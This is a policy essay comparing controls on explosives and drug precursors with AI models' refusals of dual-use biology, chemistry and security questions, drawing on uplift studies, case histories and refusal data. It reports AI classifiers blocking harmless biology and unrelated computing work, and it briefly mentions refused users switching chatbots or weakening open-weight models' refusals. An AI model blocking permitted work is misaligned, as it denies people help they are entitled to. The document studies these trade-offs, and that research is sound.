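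Attackers still got hold of regulated chemicals, and in a number of cases that police investigated, they had done so legally, or at least without stealing them. The European Commission calls homemade explosives the most common type in recent terrorist attacks, citing Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, and Manchester and Parsons Green in 2017, among others. The assessment puts the cost of attacks with explosives at €778.8 million in 2015 and €586.3 million in 2016, well above the cost in earlier years.

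Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The assessment also lists the Madrid bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005, which happened about a decade before the rules began. The Madrid bombers used a commercial explosive from a Spanish mine, not a homemade one. The cost for 2015 may include many people whom the Paris attackers shot. The assessment also states that every terrorist attack with explosives in the EU since 2000 killed at least one person. That cannot be right, because Basque separatists and Greek anarchists set off bombs in those years that killed nobody.

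Its explanation of how the controls failed is more convincing, because it rests on what investigators found afterwards. Registers did little to deter people who planned to die. A suicide bomber has almost no reason to fear a logbook, unlike a methamphetamine producer who hopes to buy again next month. In many cases, attackers had reportedly bought chemicals in several places under their real names, and nobody in the police had seen the entries in time. The police could have used the registers to detect these attackers if they had received the entries promptly.

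The rules also depended on thousands of small shops, because many of the chemicals are in household products, and some shops did not know that they sold anything on the lists. Some countries did not carry out regular inspections. Sellers had no clear definition of a professional user. Some online marketplaces did not consider themselves bound by the rules, and 77 percent of respondents to a public consultation were worried about internet sales.

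The assessment also describes displacement, with attackers developing new recipes partly to get round the restrictions. The Commission could add a chemical to the reporting list on its own authority, and did so for three in 2016, but restricting a new chemical required a full act of the Parliament and the Council. The same kind of delay helps suppliers of designer drug precursors, although a bomber acting alone has no hired chemist to exploit it.

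It is still unclear whether the 2019 rules have done better. The European Commission held a public consultation between March and June 2025 that asked about costs, effectiveness and the threat from "alternative" precursors (European Commission, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*). An internal security strategy published that spring already included a commitment to extend the rules to more "high-risk chemicals" (European Commission, *Annexes to COM(2025)148*, 2025).

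The regulation set 2 February 2026 as the deadline for the evaluation, but more than three weeks later the European Commission described the review as still under way. The Commission's *Security and defence* tracker, updated on 5 November 2026, lists no proposal for new rules on explosives precursors. The tracker can be out of date, since it still listed the new drug precursor rules as "planned" in the month when two parliamentary committees voted on them. Still, the evaluation does not seem to have produced a public result, and the wish to add more chemicals came before it was finished.

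### Four strategies for American shops

Americans can buy many of the same chemicals without showing a licence or any identification. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) found that federal controls concentrated on imports, manufacturing, storage and bulk distribution, with far less oversight of retail sales, especially online. Its expert committee sorted 28 chemicals into three groups by priority, and every chemical in the top group was sold online.

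It then compared four strategies for shops. The table combines its descriptions with what the European experience suggests about each.

| Strategy | Whom the seller refuses | What the police can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Everyone who is not a professional | Who tried to buy, if the seller reports it |
| Licence | Anyone without a licence | Who wants the chemical, before they have it |
| Registry | Almost nobody who shows identification | Who bought it, if officers see the record in time |
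| "Business as usual plus" | Only customers who worry the seller | Whatever trained sellers notice and report |

The fourth strategy adds training, outreach and reporting to the existing rules, and the other three could include these measures too. All the new controls would apply only to private customers, to limit disruption to businesses, though the committee noted that Europe had found it hard to tell private customers from business ones.

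The committee thought any of the strategies might or might not be worth its cost, so it did not choose one and wanted a more rigorous analysis before the government regulated. On Europe, it cited preliminary evidence that the controls had made the chemicals scarcer and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents, at some cost to industry and users. It also warned against rushing into new rules after an attack. The United States had not had a major vehicle bombing since the 1990s, so there was time to consider the options.

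The committee considered substitution throughout its analysis. It rejected any rule on a single chemical, partly because it judged that the IRA had done as much damage after such controls as before. A rule on many chemicals would leave fewer substitutes, but it would not cover every explosive material. Most explosives incidents in the United States involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or the filling of fireworks, which are often easy to buy legally. Shops also sold target-shooting kits that contained the ingredients for an explosive and instructions, and no federal agency had explicit authority over their sale. A bomber used such kits in New York and New Jersey in 2016.

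Attackers could switch from explosives to knives, guns or vehicles. The relative harm of the substitute, k in the earlier accounting model, would usually be low for a knife, but not for every weapon. In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, far more than most homemade bombs have killed. A control that makes bombers switch to knives probably saves lives even if all of them still attack, but it could increase deaths if they switch to lorries.

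The share of attack damage that a ban must prevent to be worth its cost varies from year to year. Suppose that a European ban costs shops and lawful buyers €50 million a year (an invented figure). Attacks with explosives cost an average of about €683 million a year in 2015 and 2016, so in years like those the ban would pay for itself by preventing about 7 percent of the damage. In a year when attacks would have cost only €50 million without the ban, it would have to prevent all of the damage. Nobody knows which kind of year comes next, which makes the committee's reluctance to choose easier to understand.

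### American policy since 2018

Federal control has, if anything, loosened. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which required sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to guard against theft and sabotage, lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew them. In 2007 Congress had also ordered the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed rules in 2011 but had not issued final ones by July 2023.

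Voluntary programmes have expanded instead. In 2021 the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI started Operation Flashpoint, which teaches shops to recognise and report suspicious purchases. The agency estimated that about 250,000 American businesses sold, used or distributed materials that could be used to build bombs. Later that year it launched ChemLock, which offers free security advice to companies that hold dangerous chemicals.

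This is close to the committee's fourth strategy, except that the existing controls it was meant to supplement have shrunk. Training has an advantage over a ban because it hardly burdens lawful buyers. But a shop assistant can notice only what a customer shows, and a website may have no assistant. The number of businesses that officials have visited also does not indicate how many of them would refuse or report a bomber.

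### Plots in Texas, Frankfurt and Manchester

The best-known American case began in February 2011, ten years before Operation Flashpoint, when a chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas. The freight company due to deliver it had also become suspicious and contacted the local police. According to the US Justice Department, FBI agents then secretly searched Aldawsari's flat and found evidence of a bomb plot. A jury convicted him in 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

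The order never reached him, so in a sense this was a refusal too. But he had already bought other materials for the bomb without being stopped. If the supplier had only turned down the order, he could have tried another company the next day, and the FBI might never have heard of him.

In Germany, a store's report of a suspicious purchase also helped the police thwart a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt in 2015, according to the European Commission. The organisers cancelled the race. A Frankfurt court later convicted the suspect of weapons and forgery offences, but did not find it proved that he had planned to attack the race. The store's report clearly led the police to someone with dangerous material, but whether it prevented an attack is less certain, which makes the case hard to classify in a count of foiled plots.

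Neither kind of protection prevented the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, when Salman Abedi killed 22 people with a homemade bomb as they left a concert. He and his brother had obtained the chemicals while the UK was licensing public purchases under the 2013 rules. The official inquiry, chaired by John Saunders, concluded in 2023 that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to act on intelligence, and that acting on it might have prevented the attack. It could have led officers to the car where the brothers had stored the explosive. The best remaining chance to stop them therefore also depended on detection, through intelligence rather than by a shop.

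These cases are a poor sample. The public learns about successful reports through trials and about failures through inquiries, but someone who gives up after a shop refuses to sell to him leaves no recognisable record. We should therefore expect the known cases to make reporting look effective and refusal look useless, whether or not that is true.

An invented example helps to compare the two. Suppose a million customers make a purchase each year and ten of them are planning a bomb. Shop staff suspect half of the bombers and one in 1,000 of the other customers. They therefore suspect about 1,005 people, five of whom are bombers. If staff report all of them and the police take two hours to check each report, the police spend about 400 hours for every bomber they identify, which is a reasonable use of time if it leads to an arrest.

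Suppose that staff refuse the five bombers but tell nobody. If 80 percent of them succeed elsewhere, refusal stops one. If staff sell and report instead, and the police catch three of the five, reporting stops three. Doing both should be slightly better, since 20 percent of the two who escape the police would give up after being refused, bringing the total to 3.4. But a refusal may also warn a buyer to move quickly or hide the evidence. If the police then catch only two, the total falls to 2.6, which is fewer than reporting alone would stop.

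Different numbers could easily reverse this result. If the police fail to follow up a sale to a bomber, the bomber keeps the chemical, and the European registers show how easily this can happen. Where officers cannot respond within hours, refusing and reporting together is probably safer. Refusing and reporting have separate effects, and a shop that only refuses gives up what may be the larger one. AI companies face the same question when they decide whether to report a dangerous conversation as well as refuse it.

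### How long it would take to measure a fall in attacks

Even with perfect records, it would take a very long time to see whether a retail control had reduced bombings. Suppose a region averages ten attacks a year and a new rule cuts that average to seven. That would be a great success, but one year's count would be weak evidence of it. Chance would produce seven or fewer attacks in about 22 percent of years without the rule, and ten or more in about 17 percent of years with it.

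These figures assume that attacks follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events that happen independently at a steady rate. In this model the variance of a count equals its average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent level of significance, researchers would need about n years of data before the rule and n years after it, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 + 7) / (10 − 7)² ≈ 15

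The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The sum 10 + 7 reflects the random variation in the two periods, and 10 − 7 is the effect researchers hope to detect. They would need about 30 years of data in all. Even if they knew the old average exactly, they would need about eight years of data from after the rule. The EU replaced its first set of rules after less than six and a half years.

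The same formula gives very different answers for other cases.

| What researchers count | Size of the fall | Data needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attacks a year | 30% | 15 years each |
| Ten attacks a year | 70% | 2 years each |
| One attack a year, as in a single country | 30% | 148 years each |
| Ten attacks a year, with three times the variance | 30% | 44 years each |
| 1,000 police cases a year | 30% | Less than 2 months each |

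The fourth row is probably closest to reality, because attacks come in waves. The European Commission reports 57 terrorist incidents in the EU in 2019, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. These counts include every kind of weapon, but chance alone would almost never turn 120 into 58 if the underlying rate were steady. Wars, propaganda and imitation push the numbers up and down. A chemical rule that started in January 2024 would have appeared to cut incidents roughly in half. The actual rule started in February 2021, so someone who simply compared 2019 with 2023 would conclude that it had doubled the number of incidents.

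The drop in police cases that some countries reported is interesting because these cases are common enough to analyse quickly. However, like counts of methamphetamine laboratories, they partly reflect police effort. Better reporting by shops should also raise the number of cases at first, so a country where the rules were working well could have the worst-looking statistics.

Comparing countries that ban sales with countries that license them is not a reliable way to measure the effect of a ban. Governments that fear an attack are probably quicker to impose one, and a buyer can cross an open border or order from abroad. Most member states also have so few bombings that the comparison would need centuries of data.

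Attack counts also leave out people who considered an attack but never started one. Some may have dropped the idea when they heard about the rules, and others may never have been serious, but nobody can interview a representative sample of either group. Shops could count refusals, but most of the people they refuse presumably want to clean a pool or kill weeds, so 5,000 refusals in a year could include 20 would-be bombers or none.

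People who know the most about foiled plots often cannot publish what they know. The 2018 assessment left out details of attacks and incidents because they might expose weaknesses or harm investigations, and the Manchester inquiry heard much of its intelligence evidence in closed sessions. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but when an official says that a seller's report stopped an attack, outsiders usually cannot check whether the police were already watching the suspect.

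Governments could learn more from test purchases than from another count of attacks. Officials could send trained buyers to a random sample of shops and websites, then record how many refused to sell and how many reports arrived within the 24-hour limit. Running these tests before and after a rule change would show within months whether sellers behaved differently. If ten of 100 shops refused the test buyer, r in the accounting model would be about 0.1, but researchers would still have to guess where a real bomber would go after being refused.

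## Refusals by AI models on dual-use questions

Unlike a shop that refuses to sell a physical product, an AI model that refuses to answer a question withholds only information, which the user may be able to find elsewhere. Much of the information people ask chatbots for about biology, chemistry and computer security is *dual-use*, meaning it has lawful uses but can also help someone cause serious harm. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, and the model usually cannot tell which of them is asking. Whether a refusal reduces harm depends on how much the answer would have added to what the person could find anyway.

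### What stands between a request and an answer

Developers use many examples, not a fixed list of banned questions, to train their models to decline certain requests. The same model may therefore refuse a question in one conversation and answer it in the next.

Many developers also use classifiers, separate programs that screen messages for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when the company's safeguards flag a question to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic is in effect choosing the refused user's substitute, so a harmless user still gets some help and a dangerous one gets less than the best model could give.

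A developer can also close an account or contact the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might tell the police about a user if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In June 2025 it banned an account for violent content and considered telling the Canadian police, but did not because it decided that the case did not meet its threshold. The account's owner carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI later found that the ban had not kept the attacker off the service, because the attacker had a second account.

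Reporting every flagged conversation would not help, though. Suppose, using invented figures, that one session in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and that classifiers flag 95 percent of those sessions and 5 percent of all others. Only about one flagged session in 5,000 would involve an attacker. Staff would have to narrow the list a great deal before calling anyone, much as police have to sift through shops' suspicious-transaction reports.

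Verified access lets professionals past some of these barriers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly, because it does more in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for access through a verification programme. OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2026, when it judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company at first limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

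Verification, like a licence to buy chemicals, lets whoever controls access judge the person as well as the request. It probably suits a university laboratory better than a student or an independent researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

### How much AI helps novices

*Uplift* is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what they could do without it. If a model provides no uplift, refusing prevents no harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites two early studies, an OpenAI study of 100 people and an exercise by the research organisation RAND. Neither found that AI was significantly more useful than the internet for planning biological attacks, but both tested models that are now several generations old.

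The best laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

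So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly the most that classifiers could have prevented, which seems to have been fairly little for mid-2025 models and complete beginners.

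The result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity research group SecureBio, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, a step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, but only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method. Twelve succeeded, 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29.

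Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that had looked like poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that society should not rely on inexperience to prevent misuse, since the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. Repeating the trial with current models could well show more uplift, but better advice on one computer-based step does not guarantee that a beginner will complete the others.

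AI's benefit to novices was already large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. They assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work either with AI or with the internet alone, and the other ten alternated between the two. The study's main finding is that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times.

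Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28 percent, experts 22 percent, and novices without AI 5 percent. But the comparison favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI gave no advantage on one task, in which both groups received the key scientific paper. The group with AI scored 53 percent and the group without it scored 58 percent. On other tasks, much of the models' help seems to have been in finding the right source. If so, refusals should matter least when the user already knows where to look.

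Amazon ran a much larger study of attack planning, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 527 participants had some scientific education but no expertise. Some wrote plans using only a search engine, some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

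The researchers counted uplift as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the uplift for radiological plans met this test. In the chemical domain, graders judged 69 percent of the AI-assisted plans to contain expert-level instruction, but the model provided no material uplift over a search engine.

Amazon then retrained the model on examples of the problem and updated its filters. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a safeguard. But nobody carried out the plans, and a test this strict will miss smaller amounts of help.

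The participants in all three studies lacked expertise, so the results cannot show how much AI helps a trained scientist. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company says it is somewhat uncertain about this. Experts may gain less from basic explanations, but they are better at spotting wrong answers and need less practice to use the right ones.

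### Where a refused user can turn

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as the change in ability that results from access to AI. Most studies therefore compare people who have AI with people who have none. But someone refused by one chatbot can usually use another. To estimate what the refusal prevents, researchers would have to compare the refused answer with the best one still available.

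A search engine is the easiest alternative to an AI model, and it was nearly good enough in three of Amazon's four domains. Refusing questions in those three probably prevents little harm, though it may still delay a hesitant person.

Other commercial models are almost as easy to reach. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, found that some accepted a refusal and others left. One said that after refusals from ChatGPT, "I opted for Gemini." The people interviewed were not seeking weapons, but someone who was could switch models in the same few seconds.

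Commercial safeguards do not always hinder people seeking dual-use information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 percent of participants with AI did not mention any difficulty getting such information, though some may have met refusals without reporting them. The models date from 2025, and companies have tightened their safeguards on biology since then.

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. No company sees the conversation, so nobody can close the account or report the user, and users can often make the model refuse less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate covers general ability, but the gap in dangerous biology could be wider or narrower.

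The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, an American company that aims to build open models, describes a trial that matters for displacement because it compared an unreleased version of a model with a model people could already use. Novices used either the unreleased version of Beam or Kimi K3, an available Chinese model, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. Because only three people scored above zero, the trial can't show which model helps more, but it suggests that neither made the task easy for most beginners.

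Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising for open-weight models than training them to refuse, because a model can't give out information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered dual-use biology out of the data for fairly small models. The models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, with little or no loss of ability elsewhere, and later training did not easily restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use the missing information if someone gave it to them in the conversation. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know which documents they need. It is also less certain to work for a large model that can infer the missing facts from ordinary science.

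The value of a leading model's refusal depends partly on how far behind the alternatives are. Suppose the best commercial models can first give a certain kind of dangerous help in January, and open-weight models catch up in October. Refusals then matter most during those nine months. That could be long enough to repair a software flaw that the models had found, but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

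### The Las Vegas and Palm Springs explosions

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before fireworks and fuel in the truck exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

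ChatGPT seems to have answered at least some of these questions. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. The answers probably made little difference, and a refusal might have delayed Livelsberger by a few minutes. He had years of military training, he used goods that are legal to buy, and he could have used a search engine to find out whether a state allows fireworks.

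The second case is harder to judge. On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The following month, federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying him ammonium nitrate. According to the criminal complaint, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched explosions a few days before Park came to stay with him in the winter before the attack.

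Prosecutors did not report that the application refused. The application may have helped Bartkus more than ChatGPT helped Livelsberger, because Bartkus had no comparable training and built a far more destructive bomb. But he also had the internet and an alleged accomplice, Park, who shared his views and could obtain the main ingredient, fertiliser. Park died in custody weeks after his arrest, so no trial examined how much each source contributed. A supplier who refused to sell the fertiliser, or reported the order, might have had a better chance of stopping the attack than a chatbot that refused to answer.

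In both cases the models apparently did not refuse, or not completely, so neither is evidence that refusals fail. Refusals that made someone give up rarely come to light, as with shops, but AI companies can look for them more easily than shops can because they may still have the conversation. After an attack, a company could give independent experts the attacker's questions and the model's answers, and ask how much a search engine or an open-weight model would have provided on the same day. The experts could publish their conclusion without the answers.

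### Refusals of legitimate questions

Biologists had the clearest complaint about refusals in 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic changed the safeguards to block about 85 percent fewer biology questions, to reduce mistakes. If almost none of the newly allowed questions were dangerous, most of the original blocks had protected nobody. Anthropic may also have accepted slightly more risk to make the product more useful. It still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so legitimate researchers in those fields gained the least unless they could get verified access.

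Fable 5.1, released in September, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards. Because almost nothing else differs between them, comparing their scores directly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance on computing tasks. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on a test of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) highlights Anthropic's explanation that cybersecurity safeguards had interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

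According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". This can be reasonable when a single missed request could contribute to a disaster. It is harder to justify when a refused attacker could get the same help elsewhere, because blocking then prevents less harm while burdening lawful users just as much.

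None of these figures measures how much time or research people lost. A programmer whose question goes to a weaker model may hardly notice, while a toxicologist may have to abandon an analysis. Developers could learn more by asking a random sample of blocked users what they were doing and how long the block delayed them. They would need to check the answers, since an attacker would also claim to have a legitimate purpose.

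### The dispute over cryptography

If a discovery exists only inside a laboratory, a user who is refused it cannot get it elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI reported such discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

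According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the AI companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. They do not consider the weaknesses in encryption an immediate threat to the public, and newer standards designed to resist quantum computers don't share them. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

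Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use. But it argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

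The companies largely agree with her and cite the article in their statement. The main disagreement is with officials who wanted the research itself paused. Anthropic had also been more open when less was at stake. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two improved attacks, neither of which affected any system in use.

The companies' account supports Goldwasser's point about containment. If two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, a third could do the same. The companies did not say in the statement whether they found the *same* weaknesses, which would be much stronger evidence that others are close to finding them too.

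Even so, secrecy can be useful if it lasts until the repairs are done. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Most of that work will be finished in time if a hostile government needs another year to find the weaknesses, but not if it needs only two months. Messages already intercepted and stored would remain at risk in either case. A pause in research could make things worse by delaying the discovery of other weaknesses that need repair.

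The new safeguards on the models may stop a criminal who depends on a commercial chatbot, but they cannot stop a government that has its own capable models and mathematicians.

### Following people after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to following users after a refusal, using public collections of conversations with 15 AI models. People who ask risky questions tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Kireyev instead compared cases where a model refused a question in one conversation and answered a nearly identical one in another. Because models' responses vary partly by chance, the difference in what these users do next is mostly due to the refusal.

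In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal made the user less likely to send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

A refusal therefore makes some people leave and others try again, but the data cover only conversations within the service. Someone who stopped writing may have given up or opened another chatbot. The data also come largely from enthusiasts and testers using older models. No published study seems to follow refused users from one service to another.

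Researchers could measure displacement without using dangerous content. They could pay participants to complete a harmless but unfamiliar task, such as working out how to restore an unusual old camera, and program an assistant to treat one essential part of it as forbidden. Participants would work in a browser that also offered a search engine, rival assistants and an open-weight model, all under the researchers' control. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups.

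| What the assistant does | What the group would reveal |
|---|---|
| Answers the question | How many people succeed without a refusal |
| Refuses, but the alternatives answer | How many people succeed elsewhere |
| Refuses, and most alternatives refuse too | Whether wider refusal makes more people give up |
| Refuses and warns that it records attempts | Whether the warning deters people or only sends them elsewhere |
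| Passes the question to a weaker model | Whether a partial answer stops people from looking further |

Suppose that 60 percent of people succeed when the assistant answers and 45 percent succeed when it alone refuses. Dividing 45 by 60 gives 0.75, a rough estimate of s, the share of refused attempts that succeed elsewhere in the earlier accounting model. Blind grading of the finished work would give a rough idea of k, since a substitute source may lead to a worse result. To detect a difference of that size with the power and significance level used earlier for attack counts, researchers would need

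n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

people in each group, or about 850 in all. That is larger than Amazon's study but much cheaper per person, because it needs no weapons experts.

A volunteer who wants to earn a few dollars is a poor model of a committed attacker. The researchers could partly address this by randomly varying the payment for success. If a $200 bonus made people search much harder than a $5 bonus, s probably rises with motivation, and refusals would mainly stop people who are only mildly interested.

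A second study could follow volunteers in their everyday use of chatbots. They would install software that records each refusal, its broad topic, and whether they next go to a search engine, another chatbot or neither. The software would process this on their own computers, skip questions about weapons, and never send researchers the text of a conversation. Combining these records with Kireyev's method would separate the effect of a refusal from the habits of people who tend to get refused. The records would also show how many legitimate users move to a service with weaker safeguards after a mistaken refusal, and whether they come back.

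## When refusal lowered harm and when it moved it

In the broadest count of successes and failures, Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures against drug precursors and judged 14 measures effective and 23 ineffective. They attribute the failures to three causes: some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using, some affected only small producers, and others lost their effect when suppliers found new sources or routes.

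A 2005 US rule controlled mixtures containing a chemical used to make heroin, but heroin producers normally bought that chemical pure, and the government had controlled the pure form since 1989. Heroin prices, purity and seizures did not change. The reviewers add that the rule may have blocked the mixtures as a substitute before producers needed one. That is plausible, since cocaine processors may have switched to sodium permanganate during the 17 years when it was uncontrolled. But a study cannot distinguish a rule that works this way from one that has no effect, because neither changes the data.

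### Testing the count of 14

Judging by the reviewers' totals by country and drug, four of the 14 measures they counted almost certainly qualify only because police found fewer laboratories, so 14 out of 37 is not a success rate of 38 percent. The four are the limits on shop sales that Oregon and Mississippi introduced in 2005, Mississippi's later prescription rule, and the American state laws taken together. For the two shop limits, the reviewed studies measured only laboratories. Researchers also checked prices after the prescription rule, and both prices and use after the state laws, and found no significant change. Fewer laboratories are a real benefit, but they don't show that the drug became scarcer.

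The list also counts some events twice. It treats the 1995 US rule and the supplier closures of the same year as two successes, though both refer to a single collapse in supply. It also counts Mexico's decision to tighten controls in January 2005 separately from the import limits that followed in November. If each pair counts once and the four laboratory results no longer count as successes, 8 of 35 measures were effective, or 23 percent. Two of the eight, Mexico's 2008 ban and an Australian rule of 2006, had only modest effects.

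The comparison between retail and wholesale rules also changes. The seven retail measures that the reviewers counted as effective seem to include the US rules of 1995 and 1997, which Giommoni had classed as wholesale controls a year earlier. Without those two rules and the four laboratory results, the Australian rule is the only retail measure in the review that preceded a fall in any indicator of drug use or harm.

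But some of the 23 failures may not be failures. The number of laboratories in Oregon was already close to zero before its prescription rule, so the rule could hardly reduce it. The only test of a 2005 Texas law used treatment admissions. Two US rules on cocaine chemicals count as failures even though seizures fell after one and the price rose after the other. Several of the successes also rest on a single indicator. None of the studies looked closely at enforcement, so a rule could have failed because nobody enforced it.

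The reviewers class 24 of the 26 studies as interrupted time series, though that label must include a few that compared states with one another. Twelve of the studies come from James Cunningham's team, which also supplied all the evidence for the four Mexican successes. None of the 26 covers fentanyl or explosives, and the most recent measure dates from 2010. The review is good evidence that wholesale controls can reduce harm, but it gives little basis for estimating how often they do.

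### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases, including explosives controls and AI refusals, which the review did not cover. Each duration covers only the period that was measured.

| Case | Control point | Substitutes | Actors | First effect | Duration | Final harm | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supplier closures and rules, 1995 | Distributors | New suppliers, imports | Large producers | Price tripled, purity collapsed | 4 to 18 months | Hospital admissions halved at the peak | Registration and records |
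| US pharmacy limits, 2004–06 | Pharmacies | Imports, smurfing | Small producers, many of them users | Laboratories down 36% | Several states rebounded by 2009 | No visible change in use; probably fewer fires | Identity checks, limits, weaker remedies |
| Mississippi prescription rule, 2010 | Doctors and pharmacies | Tablets from nearby states, imports | Small producers | Laboratories down by at least half | At least two years | No change in price; fewer endangered children | Contacting a doctor, sometimes a fee |
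| Czech pharmacy rules, 2009 | Pharmacies | Tablets from abroad | Small producers | Pharmacy sales fell | Not measured | No fall in arrests or poisonings | Not measured |
| Mexican controls, 2005–08 | Importers and one large company | P2P method | Large traffickers | Treatment admissions fell by about two-thirds | Shortage of about 18 months | Lower for some years, then much higher | Loss of a common decongestant |
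| US permanganate rule, 2006 | Bulk traders | Few known | Cocaine processors | Price rose by 37 to 100% | At least seven years | Use fell by a third, with rival explanations | Registration and records |
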